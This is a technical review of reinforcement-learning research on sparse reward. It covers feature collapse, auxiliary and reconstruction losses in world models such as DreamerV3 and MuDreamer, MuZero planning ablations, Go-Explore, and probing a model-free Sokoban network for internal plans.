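The feature rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in the features. If every state has the same non-zero features, the rank is 1, and adjusting the last layer's weights raises or lowers all values together. The agent then can't learn, for example, that a square beside a door is worth more than other squares unless earlier layers change too. If all the features are zero, the rank is 0.

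Lyle and colleagues prove that features vanish in a simplified case, where infinitely many output layers with fixed random weights share the same features and the policy never earns a reward. The features then follow

$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a feature that is equal in every state keeps 90% of its size after ten units of training time. A feature whose expected value halves with each move keeps only 0.6%. The differences between states therefore disappear long before the part that all states share. Real networks have fewer output layers and learn in discrete steps, so the theorem is only a rough guide to their behaviour.

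The experiments fit the theorem fairly well. Lyle and colleagues trained three agents on Montezuma's Revenge and on Pong, a table-tennis game with frequent reward. The agents were double DQN, which corrects for DQN's overestimated values; QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of their average; and double DQN with the added task of predicting random signals. Each agent had three runs of 200 million frames. Feature rank declined steadily only in Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is sparse, and the collapse was most pronounced in QR-DQN. QR-DQN is also the closest to the case in the theorem, because it has many outputs that all have to fit zero.

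Feature rank can fall even when rewards are frequent. Lyle and colleagues also tested Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, on all 57 Atari games, and its feature rank fell in most of them after the first 10 million frames. In games where Rainbow stayed below human level, the runs with low feature rank scored less than half the human average. Some agents with high feature rank also failed, so distinct features appear necessary but not sufficient for progress.

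### Sparse Pong and a repair

In ordinary Pong, a beginner loses almost every point and receives −1 each time, so it has plenty of non-zero reward to learn from. Lyle and colleagues removed this penalty, leaving only the reward for scoring. In one unlucky run, the agent's features collapsed, and it made no progress until they had recovered. This order suggests that the collapse was blocking learning, but it is a single run, and a few lucky points could have both restored the features and improved the agent's play.

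Stronger evidence comes from preventing the collapse. Lyle and colleagues gave the network ten extra outputs and trained each to stay close to a scaled-up copy of what it had produced before training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{10} \big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $g_i(x;\theta)$ is the $i$-th extra output for screen $x$, $\theta_0$ is the network's initial weights, and $\beta$ is 100. The method, Initial Feature Regularization, uses no information about reward, actions or future screens. Plain double DQN earned no reward on Montezuma's Revenge throughout training. With the extra loss, double DQN still explored only through occasional random actions, but it overtook plain Rainbow in the last 40 million frames.

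This suggests another reason for DQN's score of zero. If the features have collapsed by the time the agent reaches the first key, the network may be unable to learn from the reward. Poor exploration is also part of the problem, since agents with a good novelty bonus scored far higher.

To test whether the last layer simply needed some distinct features, Lyle and colleagues attached the outputs of a fixed, untrained network to the agent's own features. Performance did not improve, so the extra loss must have helped by keeping the earlier layers able to learn. The extra loss also slowed learning in games such as Asteroids and James Bond, though less so in a wider network. In separate tests on handwritten digits, small networks got worse at fitting each new set of labels, but networks with about a million parameters and only a thousand images to fit did not. Collapse could therefore be less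 of a problem in much larger agents.

Predicting random signals also raised feature rank and scores on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent predicts the signals' discounted future sum, as it does with reward. That sum depends on which screens come next, so the network still learns something about where its behaviour leads, rather like a successor representation. Initial Feature Regularization also raised scores on this game, without predicting the future. An improvement from a predictive loss therefore doesn't show that the agent needed what it learned from predicting, because almost any steady training signal might have kept its features distinct.

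### Learning from what the agent sees and does

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues supplemented the reward signal by adding three auxiliary tasks to a policy-gradient agent with a memory. They called the resulting agent UNREAL. In *pixel control*, the agent learns which actions most change the brightness of each part of the screen. In *reward prediction*, it predicts the next reward from three successive frames of a stored episode. In *value replay*, it trains its value function again on stored experience.

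The tasks differ in how much they can help when reward is rare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes reward prediction as a response to sparse reward. But until the agent has found a reward, the correct prediction is always zero, so the task cannot teach it to distinguish one screen from another. Value replay has the same weakness. Pixel control trains the network from the first step, because the screen changes whether or not the agent scores. It also comes closest to teaching a world model, since the network has to learn which actions affect which parts of the screen.

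UNREAL learned about ten times faster than earlier agents on three-dimensional mazes and reached 87% of expert human performance on average. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the auxiliary tasks do not choose the agent's actions. They change the features that the policy uses, so they are not an exploration bonus. The paper also warns that too much weight on pixel control could draw the agent toward random visual change, which is similar to the noisy-television problem.

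In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained an agent in similar mazes, where the goal often moved. The agent had to predict the distance to visible surfaces (depth) and recognise when it had returned to an earlier location (*loop closure*). Mirowski and colleagues report that these tasks dramatically improved learning speed and final performance, which approached human level. The mazes were much easier to explore than Montezuma's Revenge, because a wandering agent could collect fruit for small rewards and would eventually come across the goal. Depth and loop closure supply the information for a state map by describing the agent's current surroundings and past route, but neither task requires the agent to predict what an action would change.

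In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019), Gregor and colleagues trained an agent's memory to predict future images from a sequence of actions. A separate decoder could then recover the layout of a three-dimensional world from this memory, along with the agent's position and direction. Predicting several steps ahead was critical for a stable map, and agents with the predictive loss needed less experience to learn their tasks than strong model-free agents did. This is good evidence that predicting observations can produce a map, but not that reward would have produced one without the predictive loss.

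### DreamerV3 with half its training signals removed

The most direct comparison of reward with observation as a source of features comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. DreamerV3's world model compresses each observation into a code. From this code and a memory of earlier steps, it predicts the reward, predicts whether the attempt continues and reconstructs the observation:

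$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the code, $h_t$ the memory, $x_t$ the observation, and $r_t$ the reward; $c_t$ is 1 if the attempt continues and 0 if it ends. Another loss trains the model to predict the next code before it sees the next observation. In Minecraft, the image alone provides 12,288 numbers at every step, while the reward is a single number that is nearly always zero.

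Hafner and colleagues trained two reduced versions of the agent on 14 varied tasks. In the first, the reward and value predictors still learned, but their errors no longer changed the codes, so the codes depended mainly on reconstruction. In the second, reconstruction errors no longer changed the codes, so reward and value shaped them. Both versions still trained their policies on reward.

Removing the reconstruction signal reduced performance much more. Hafner and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on reconstruction, and that the reward and value signals improve it further on some tasks. The 2025 journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, keeps this conclusion and contrasts DreamerV3 with earlier algorithms that often relied on task-specific signals alone. Neither version breaks the result down by how often each task gives reward,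 so the experiment doesn't show whether reconstruction matters most where reward is rarest.

The ablation suggests that reward alone would not have formed equally good features in this agent. But it may overstate the value of images in particular as a training signal. The easiest way to make the next code predictable is to give every state the same code. Hafner and colleagues guard against this by switching off the loss for predicting codes once it falls below a threshold. Reconstruction also helps, because identical codes could not reproduce different images. An agent without reconstruction might therefore fail because its codes carry too little information, a problem that another signal could perhaps have prevented.

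DreamerV3 also needed special treatment of the reward signal. Many algorithms divide returns by their typical range so that the same settings work for small and large rewards. If an agent has found no reward, prediction errors might still make its estimated returns range from 0 to 0.001. Dividing by that range magnifies the errors a thousandfold, and the agent may pursue them instead of exploring. DreamerV3 scales down large returns but leaves small ones unchanged. In a separate set of ablations, this was one of the agent's most important stabilising techniques. DreamerV3's reward and value predictors also start with output weights of zero, so they don't predict imaginary rewards at the start of training. In the equations that Lyle and colleagues use, the features would not change while both the output weights and the reward were zero, so this choice might also delay collapse.

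Rich features alone don't lead an agent to the reward, because reconstruction can teach it about the states it visits but doesn't give it an incentive to explore further. On Deep Sea, a grid version of the combination lock, DreamerV3 scored 0.00, while Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free agent with a built-in exploration method, scored a perfect 1.00.

### A world model without reconstruction

Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, tested whether other training signals could replace image reconstruction. They removed the reconstruction signal from DreamerV3 and kept the prediction of the next code. They also trained the world model to predict values and to infer the agent's last action from the previous state and the new image. Inferring the action provides feedback at every step, with or without reward.

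On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, MuDreamer averaged 785 points out of 1,000, compared with 740 for DreamerV3. Its average fell to 629 without value prediction, 648 without action prediction, and 505 without either. Action prediction helped significantly on tasks with sparse reward, such as making a one-legged robot hop. The full agent retained the contents of the image without relying on reconstruction. A separate decoder, whose errors could not affect the agent, redrew the scene accurately from the agent's codes.

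MuDreamer did need protection against collapse. Burchi and Timofte used *batch normalization*, which rescales each feature according to how much it varies across a batch of examples. When they replaced it with a method that works on each example separately, the features became constant on some tasks, and the average score fell to 690. Lyle and colleagues had seen features collapse in agents that predicted little except zero reward. MuDreamer's agents had a world model and most of their tasks gave frequent reward, so collapse isn't limited to tasks with rare reward.

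In another experiment, Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of moving cars. DreamerV3's average score fell to 84 because it reproduced details of the traffic and lost the robot's body. MuDreamer blurred the background, kept the body and averaged 517. Reconstruction favours whatever takes up most of the image, while reward and action help to identify the parts that matter for the task. An agent that rarely receives reward may therefore need both predictions about observations, to keep its features informative, and some link to action or reward, to keep them relevant.

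### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero's model, which predicts only rewards, values and moves, has no such link to its observations. In the room with the key, it could treat two wallpaper patterns as the same state without any loss, since neither affects the return. In a comparison by Hafner and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored 0 and DreamerV3 scored 1,852, with 200 million frames each. PPO, which has no world model, scored 2,368, so the lack of observation prediction does not fully explain MuZero's score.

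*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries et al., 2021) compared the internal state that MuZero's model predicts after a series of actions with the one it computes from the real observation at that point. The two can diverge, and nothing in the original training objective directly prevents this. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He et al., 2023) tested how well the model evaluates policies that differ from the ones MuZero has played. It did so poorly, which limits how much planning can further improve the policy. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its policy network steers the search toward familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

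This weakness matters most where reward is rare. To find its first reward, or a better one, an agent has to try actions it doesn't normally take, and MuZero's model predicts the results of those actions worst. A planner using this model may be good at refining a strategy that already earns reward but unable to predict where an unfamiliar route would lead.

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues published in 2021, adds a *consistency loss* that trains the model's predicted next state to match the state it computes from the actual next image. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct the screen from the predicted states. The reconstructions largely matched the real screens only when the model was trained with the consistency loss. So a model trained mainly on reward and value can omit much of what is on the screen, although adding a single loss is enough to restore it.

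After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, MuZero averaged 56% of human performance and EfficientZero 190%, according to a comparison by Burchi and Timofte. EfficientZero adds a consistency loss and two other changes to MuZero. In an ablation by Ye and colleagues, removing the consistency loss lowered performance more than removing either of the other changes. EfficientZero's gain over MuZero varied widely between games. In Breakout, where hitting bricks earns points frequently, the score rose from 48 to 406. In Private Eye, where reward is sparse, it rose only from 56 to 100, compared with a human score of 69,571. The consistency loss helped the agent learn more from its experience, but the agent still had to encounter the reward.

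### One task with two reward functions

These experiments change the loss and keep the reward fixed. Two tasks used by Burchi and Timofte make it possible to compare rewards instead. In both, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. One version gives partial reward as the pole rises, and the other gives reward only when the pole is almost upright and the cart is near the centre. The agents below learned from camera images for one million steps, and the maximum score is 1,000.

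| Agent | Training signal besides reward | Frequent reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 692 | 155 |
| CURL | Matching two crops of the same image | 763 | 236 |
| DrQ-v2 | None, but it trains on shifted copies of each image | 859 | 707 |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructing images, predicting the next code | 819 | 793 |
| MuDreamer | Inferring actions, predicting the next code | 823 | 582 |

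Without the partial reward, DreamerV3 loses almost none of its score, while SAC, a standard model-free agent, loses more than three quarters. This is consistent with predicting observations replacing some of the information that frequent reward provides. But DrQ-v2, which has neither a world model nor a predictive loss, did better with sparse reward than MuDreamer. Shifting each image by a few pixels apparently helped it learn useful features from reward alone. The agents also differ in many other ways, so the table supports predictive losses as one solution but does not show that they are necessary.

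A related pair of tasks starts with the pole near upright, so even an untrained agent receives some reward immediately. All five agents scored above 950 on these tasks with either reward function. Sparse reward hurt performance only when the agent first had to find the reward. Visual difficulty adds to the problem. With car videos in the background, MuDreamer scored 794 on the swing-up task with frequent reward and 0 with sparse reward.

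Several agents here succeed under both kinds of reward, unlike the model-free agents that Zhang and colleagues tested on DoorKey and StarCraft, so researchers could test whether the sparse-reward agents contain better world models. Burchi and Timofte compare only the agents' scores. Lyle and colleagues measured feature rank in networks trained on both versions of Pong, but feature rank measures how distinct the states are to a network, and an agent can distinguish every state without knowing which state any action leads to.

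### When reward alone is enough

DrQ-v2's success supports an objection to relying on auxiliary losses. Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce perception, planning and other abilities without a separate objective for each. MuZero is a natural example, since it mastered Go, chess and shogi, which give no reward until the end of the game, without being trained to reconstruct board positions.

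The reward in these games comes late but is easy to find. Every game of Go has a winner, and because MuZero plays against itself, the two sides are equally strong. The result of one game therefore provides up to one bit of information. An attempt by a random agent in the room with the key provides only about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ bits, because failure is almost certain, so it would take about 26 billion attempts to provide one bit. MuZero also receives a detailed target at every move, since its policy network learns to copy the result of its search. Board games thus show that a distant reward can train a capable model when most episodes provide informative targets, but not that it can do so when nearly every episode ends in the same failure.

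Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, so slow learning on sparse tasks doesn't refute their hypothesis. A defender could also argue that once the agent succeeds fairly often, rare reward becomes informative and might build a world model from then on. The ablations of DreamerV3 and MuDreamer can't test this, because they remove a signal throughout training. A better test would keep the predictive losses until the agent succeeds regularly, then switch them off and change the environment so that the old routes fail. If the world model kept improving under reward alone, that would support the defender's argument.

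## Experiments that remove planning from training or from execution

The ablations described so far removed training signals, while another group of experiments removes planning. MuZero, for example, searches before every move, both during and after training. An experimenter can switch off the search after training, or train a new agent without it, and compare the scores. If an agent scores just as well without search at execution, its policy can now act well without the designers' search. If training without search lowers the score, the search was helping the policy to learn. Neither result shows what the network computes, since a policy that does well on its own may rely on memorised reactions or on a search it has learned.

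### Go-Explore

Go-Explore does all its searching during training. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, argued that earlier methods explored badly for two reasons. They lost track of promising places, and their random exploratory moves threw the agent off course when it tried to get back to one. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and repeats four steps:

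1. It chooses a *cell* from the archive. A cell is a group of similar states. In Atari games, it contains all the screens that look the same after the algorithm has shrunk them to a coarse grey image. The chance of choosing a cell is proportional to $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. A cell with $C=3$ is therefore five times as likely as one with $C=99$.
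2. It returns to the cell by loading a saved state of the game simulator.
3. It explores from there with up to 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. It adds every new cell to the archive, along with the actions that led there. If the archive already contains the cell, a route with a higher score or fewer moves replaces the old one.

In the room with the key, this procedure would remove the exponential difficulty. If the algorithm always returned to the furthest state it had reached and tried one random move, it would need four tries on average to get one move further. It would therefore open the door in about 80 tries, compared with 1.1 trillion attempts for an agent that starts again each time. The algorithm never has to predict the result of a move, because it can make the move in the simulator and then go back. The exploration phase is therefore a form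 of planning in training, with the simulator as a perfect world model.

Exploration produces only lists of actions, which fail if the game behaves differently. A second phase trains a network with PPO in a version of the game that randomly repeats the previous action. The agent starts near the end of a stored sequence, close to the final reward, and the starting point moves back as the agent learns to match the stored score. The network therefore learns from rewards that a search has already found.

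The finished agent averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about nine times the human average. The best earlier algorithm under the same rules had scored 11,618. The agent also beat the human average on Pitfall!, where no earlier algorithm had scored any points when actions were randomly repeated. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by room, position, level and keys held, the average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

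The final policy is an ordinary network with three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a recurrent layer that gives it memory. It does not use the archive or the simulator. A network with no planner attached can therefore master a sparse-reward game after a search has found the rewards.

A more controlled test of exploration used a simulated robot that received a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO with a count-based exploration bonus found no reward in 2 billion frames, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful sequences for every shelf within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 training runs then produced a reliable policy. However, Go-Explore had the advantage of being able to load saved states, which PPO could not do.

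Most real environments can't be reset to a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a goal-conditioned policy to travel back to a chosen cell. The policy follows the cells along the stored route and receives a reward for each one it reaches. With cells based on the same game knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. That is far below the 1.73 million reached with saved states, but its scores were still rising when training ended. After returning to a cell, the agent found about four times as many new cells by pursuing further goals as by acting at random. Pursuing goals had no such advantage early in training, before the policy had learned to move around. The goals still have to come from outside the network.

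### Five versions of MuZero

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) measured what search contributes at each stage. MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to choose moves afterwards, and to produce targets for its policy network. The targets come from counting how often the search tries each action. If the search runs 50 simulations, and 35, 8, 5 and 2 of them start with each of the four available actions, the network learns to give those actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04.

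Hamrick and colleagues trained five variants on eight tasks. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Variant | Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves at execution | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of look-ahead | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of look-ahead | Full search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
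| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Judging by these medians, search in training accounts for 43.6 of the 53.3 points between One-Step and full MuZero, and search at execution accounts for the other 9.7. Better targets and better experience contribute about equally. In a separate test, Hamrick and colleagues switched off search in fully trained agents, which lowered scores by a median of 7.4 points.

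One-Step still uses a model to compare single actions when it computes targets, so its 46.7% score reflects some planning. Because no variant uses search only at execution, the experiment also can't show how much search would help a policy trained without it.

The medians hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
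| Cheetah (run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (stand up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (generated mazes) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |

Acrobot and Hero both have sparse rewards, but removing search at execution reduced the score by two thirds in Acrobot and didn't reduce it in Hero. Sparse reward therefore doesn't determine whether an agent needs to plan when it acts.

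In Acrobot, the Learn variant earned essentially no reward, while Data earned some, so search seems to have helped the agent reach the reward. Learn did earn reward once its model was also trained to reconstruct observations, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a model trained only on rewards, values and moves can omit information that planning requires. In Sokoban, the Data variant solved no puzzles. Search gave it better experience, but its policy could not learn from it without targets from a deeper search.

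### Shallow search and unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also limited how far ahead the search could look during training. This made little difference in most tasks, and even in Sokoban and Go, a two-step search produced a reasonably strong policy. Deeper search helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but hurt performance in Minipacman.

Two steps can be enough because the search uses a learned value to judge the state where each imagined sequence ends. Once the values are accurate two moves from a goal, a two-step search can produce good training targets for states four moves away, and training on those targets makes the values accurate farther from the goal. Repeated shallow searches can therefore achieve much of what one deep search would, just as temporal-difference learning passes value back along a route.

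With 625 simulations per move at execution, several times the usual number, the median score fell 4.7 points below normal, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points.

MuZero's search also depends on its policy to suggest promising moves. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced this search with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions without the policy's guidance, performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. The learned values were apparently unreliable for moves that the policy seldom made. Hamrick and colleagues expect the same problem in sparse-reward tasks for any planner that relies on values without guidance from a policy. Even with a perfect world model, then, an agent can plan badly if it misjudges the states that its plans reach.

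One generalisation experiment trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. More search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, then lowered them. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new type of maze.

The argument that sparse reward favours search assumes that search can work out a good sequence of actions for each new situation. These results weaken that assumption. In Minipacman, search made up for only a small part of what the policy and values had failed to learn. However, MuZero's planner looks only a limited distance ahead and relies on learned values, so a planner that could search all the way to the goal might generalise better.

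### Board-game networks without search

In Go and chess, a policy can learn enough from search during training to play strongly with search switched off. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero won 72% of its 9×9 Go games against a program of strong amateur standard, and 40% when MuZero played without search at execution.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 on the full-size board with search, and that its network alone was rated 3,055. The gap is 2,130 points, and a difference of only 400 means odds of about ten to one. But the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

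A network can also learn from a chess engine that searches, without playing any games itself. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how the engine Stockfish would score each legal move. The network then played the move with the highest predicted score, without searching. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It was trained on about 15 billion Stockfish scores, which gave it detailed feedback on individual moves instead of a single reward at the end of each game.

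### World models that help only in training

Dreamer also uses its imagined sequences only to train its policy, called the *actor*. A critic estimates the sequences' returns, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that lead to high estimates. The actor eventually learns to choose such actions without search.

However, Dreamer's actor cannot work without the world model, because its input is the code $z_t$ and memory $h_t$ described earlier, not the camera image. At every step, the world model computes both from the new image, the last action and the previous memory. In the room with the key, the memory might record that the agent picked up the key several moves ago. Training has also shaped the code and memory to help predict what comes next, so the actor can use what the model has learned without comparing imagined futures.

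In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used planning in training but not in execution. Their method, WM-PPO, trains a language model to act in text environments where the only reward is 1 for completing the task within 40 actions. At each training step, the policy proposes four actions and carries out one of them. A separate world model predicts what each action would lead to, and a critic estimates the chance of success from there. Training then makes the preferred action more likely, by an amount that depends on how reliable similar preferences have been in real attempts. After training, the policy acts without the world model or the critic.

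Before building the full method, Gao and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn from this one-step look-ahead. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it away, an agent that compared the predicted consequences of four proposed actions before each step succeeded in 66.4% of games. They then trained the policy for a single pass on such comparisons from 500 other games. Its success rate without look-ahead rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. When they trained it on the most common of the four proposals instead, it succeeded in 56.9% of games. The improvement therefore came from the predicted consequences, and the policy kept most of the benefit without making predictions at execution.

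With a similar amount of real interaction, the full method succeeded on 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% for ordinary PPO, and on 52.9% of a harder set of science tasks, compared with 39.3%. A simpler version of WM-PPO, which used the comparisons to train only the policy, reached 88.4% and 47.2%. When Gao and colleagues replaced this version's world model with directly learned action values, it still reached 84.4% and 46.1%, so some of the full method's gain did not require a world model. The starting policies already completed 27% of the ALFWorld tasks and 21% of the science tasks, so these experiments concern learning after the first successes.

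### A learned planner that has to run

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, took the opposite approach and trained a planner to run at execution. Their system, RP1, begins each decision with a plan of all zeros. A pretrained world model predicts where the plan leads, and a critic estimates how far that is from the goal. A network then receives the plan, the estimate and the estimate's gradient, which shows how small changes to each action would alter the estimate. The network outputs a better plan, and the process repeats.

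RP1 runs the world model nine times per decision, compared with 9,000 times for the strongest conventional planner tested, which samples many plans and concentrates on the best. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube to a nearby goal, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of trials, and the conventional planner succeeded in 80.0% with the same critic. Doing nothing succeeded in 56.0%. Some of RP1's failures came from errors in the world model, which predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after a missed grasp. Retraining the world model on such failures and then retraining the planner raised success to 95.0%.

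Without its planning steps, RP1 would carry out the same plan of zeros in every situation. Sommer and Schilling designed this dependence into RP1. They supplied the world model, the repeated revisions and the objective, and training produced the rule for revising a plan. The paper compares RP1 only with other planners, so the results don't show that the task requires planning at execution. A policy trained with the same critic might do as well without it.

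### Built-in search and the pressure to learn search

Hubinger and colleagues expect built-in search, such as hard-coded tree search, to reduce the benefit of a mesa-optimizer, because the more optimization the built-in search performs, the less the network has to perform itself. In MuZero, the search compares moves, so the network can specialise in quick judgements about single positions.

Their toy model does not lead to this conclusion without a further assumption. If built-in search contributes $b$ bits of optimization, the total for each version of the environment becomes

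$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x + b$$

The same value of $x$ maximises this total for every $b$, so the best amount of learned search does not change. The conclusion does follow under either of two plausible conditions: extra optimisation brings smaller gains once performance is high, or the two searches would find the same moves. If the built-in search already finds the winning move, the network wins no more games by finding it too.

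Training in MuZero and AlphaGo Zero rewards winning games, but it also pushes the policy network to match the search's choices in every position it trains on. Where positions are too varied to memorise, the network might best predict what a search will find by carrying out something like a search itself. Built-in search could therefore weaken the pressure from the final reward while adding pressure to imitate search. The network could also learn useful patterns, such as heating a mug before putting it away, without learning to search.

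The scores of networks without search show that they learn a great deal, but not whether they learn patterns or a search procedure. Performance in Go drops so much without search that no network there can have replaced the whole search. This may be partly because a network that has to answer in a single pass doesn't have time to examine thousands of positions one after another. Hubinger and colleagues argue that limits on running time favour heuristics worked out in advance, while a memory that stores intermediate results makes learned search easier.

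Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that an ordinary DQN agent that played chess well would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays well in a single pass. Either it performs some such search, or pattern recognition can produce stronger chess than Hubinger and colleagues expected. A fair test of their claim about built-in search would compare networks of equal strength, some trained to copy a search and others trained only on game results, and look for search inside both. Researchers have reported look-ahead inside a chess network trained on search results, which suggests that built-in search does not prevent a network from learning to look ahead.

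## Searches for plans and maps inside trained networks

Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a network searches internally, so they have looked inside trained networks. The clearest case is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It forms a route for each box, revises the route and acts on it, although its designers gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure. But it was rewarded during training for each box it put in place, not only for finishing the puzzle.

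### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Here $g$ is a list of numbers from inside the network, and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. For example, a probe might read from 32 such numbers whether the agent will later enter a certain square of the room with the key, and from which side.

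A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A powerful probe might work out the answer itself from a copy of the room stored in $g$, so researchers compare it with a probe that sees only the raw input. The network might also encode the information for some purpose other than choosing moves. For example, a probe could accurately read the distance to the door because the network encodes it to predict the return, even though the agent's moves depend only on arrows painted on the floor.

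An *intervention* tests for such an effect. The experimenter changes $g$ so that the probe gives a different output, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### A Sokoban player without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a model-free network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before every move. Each run is called a *tick*.

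After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. A deep network without memory solved 96%, and a recurrent network whose memory was not laid out as a grid solved 74%. I2A, an agent with a built-in model for predicting the future, solved 84%. Two networks whose structure imitates planning algorithms solved only 56% and 57%.

Guez and colleagues also forced the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network kept running. The extra time raised the agent's success rate by about five percentage points on a set of harder levels. The recurrent network without a grid did not improve. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's success rate fell by 3.5 points, compared with 18.5 for a smaller DRC and 34 for I2A.

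A planner would be expected to generalise in this way and to benefit from extra time. However, Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, so a complicated set of learned reactions could also explain their results.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained probes to read two things about each square:

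- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

Each probe saw only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square. Most squares play no further part in a level, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers (four directions and "never"):

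$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the answer "left", precision is the proportion of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the proportion of true "left" squares that it identifies. In the second layer, the average score over the five answers is about 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's steps. Probes given only the contents of the square on the board averaged about 0.25 for box pushes and 0.23 for steps. When the probes were also given the eight neighbouring squares, the averages for box pushes were 0.95 from the network and 0.52 from the board.

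Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of future moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the agent's action a given number of steps later did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes. The network stores its plan more as directions tied to squares on the board than as a sequence of moves.

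Reading these arrows at every tick shows how the plan forms. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, which resembles *bidirectional search*. In one level, the initial plan was to push a box down through a corridor to a nearby target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the plan predicted its later behaviour better with each of the first several ticks.

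### Changing the plan

To test whether these arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's own weights to the network's memory:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

On the short route they added the probe's weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added its weights for the appropriate direction. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control in the table uses random weights of similar size instead.

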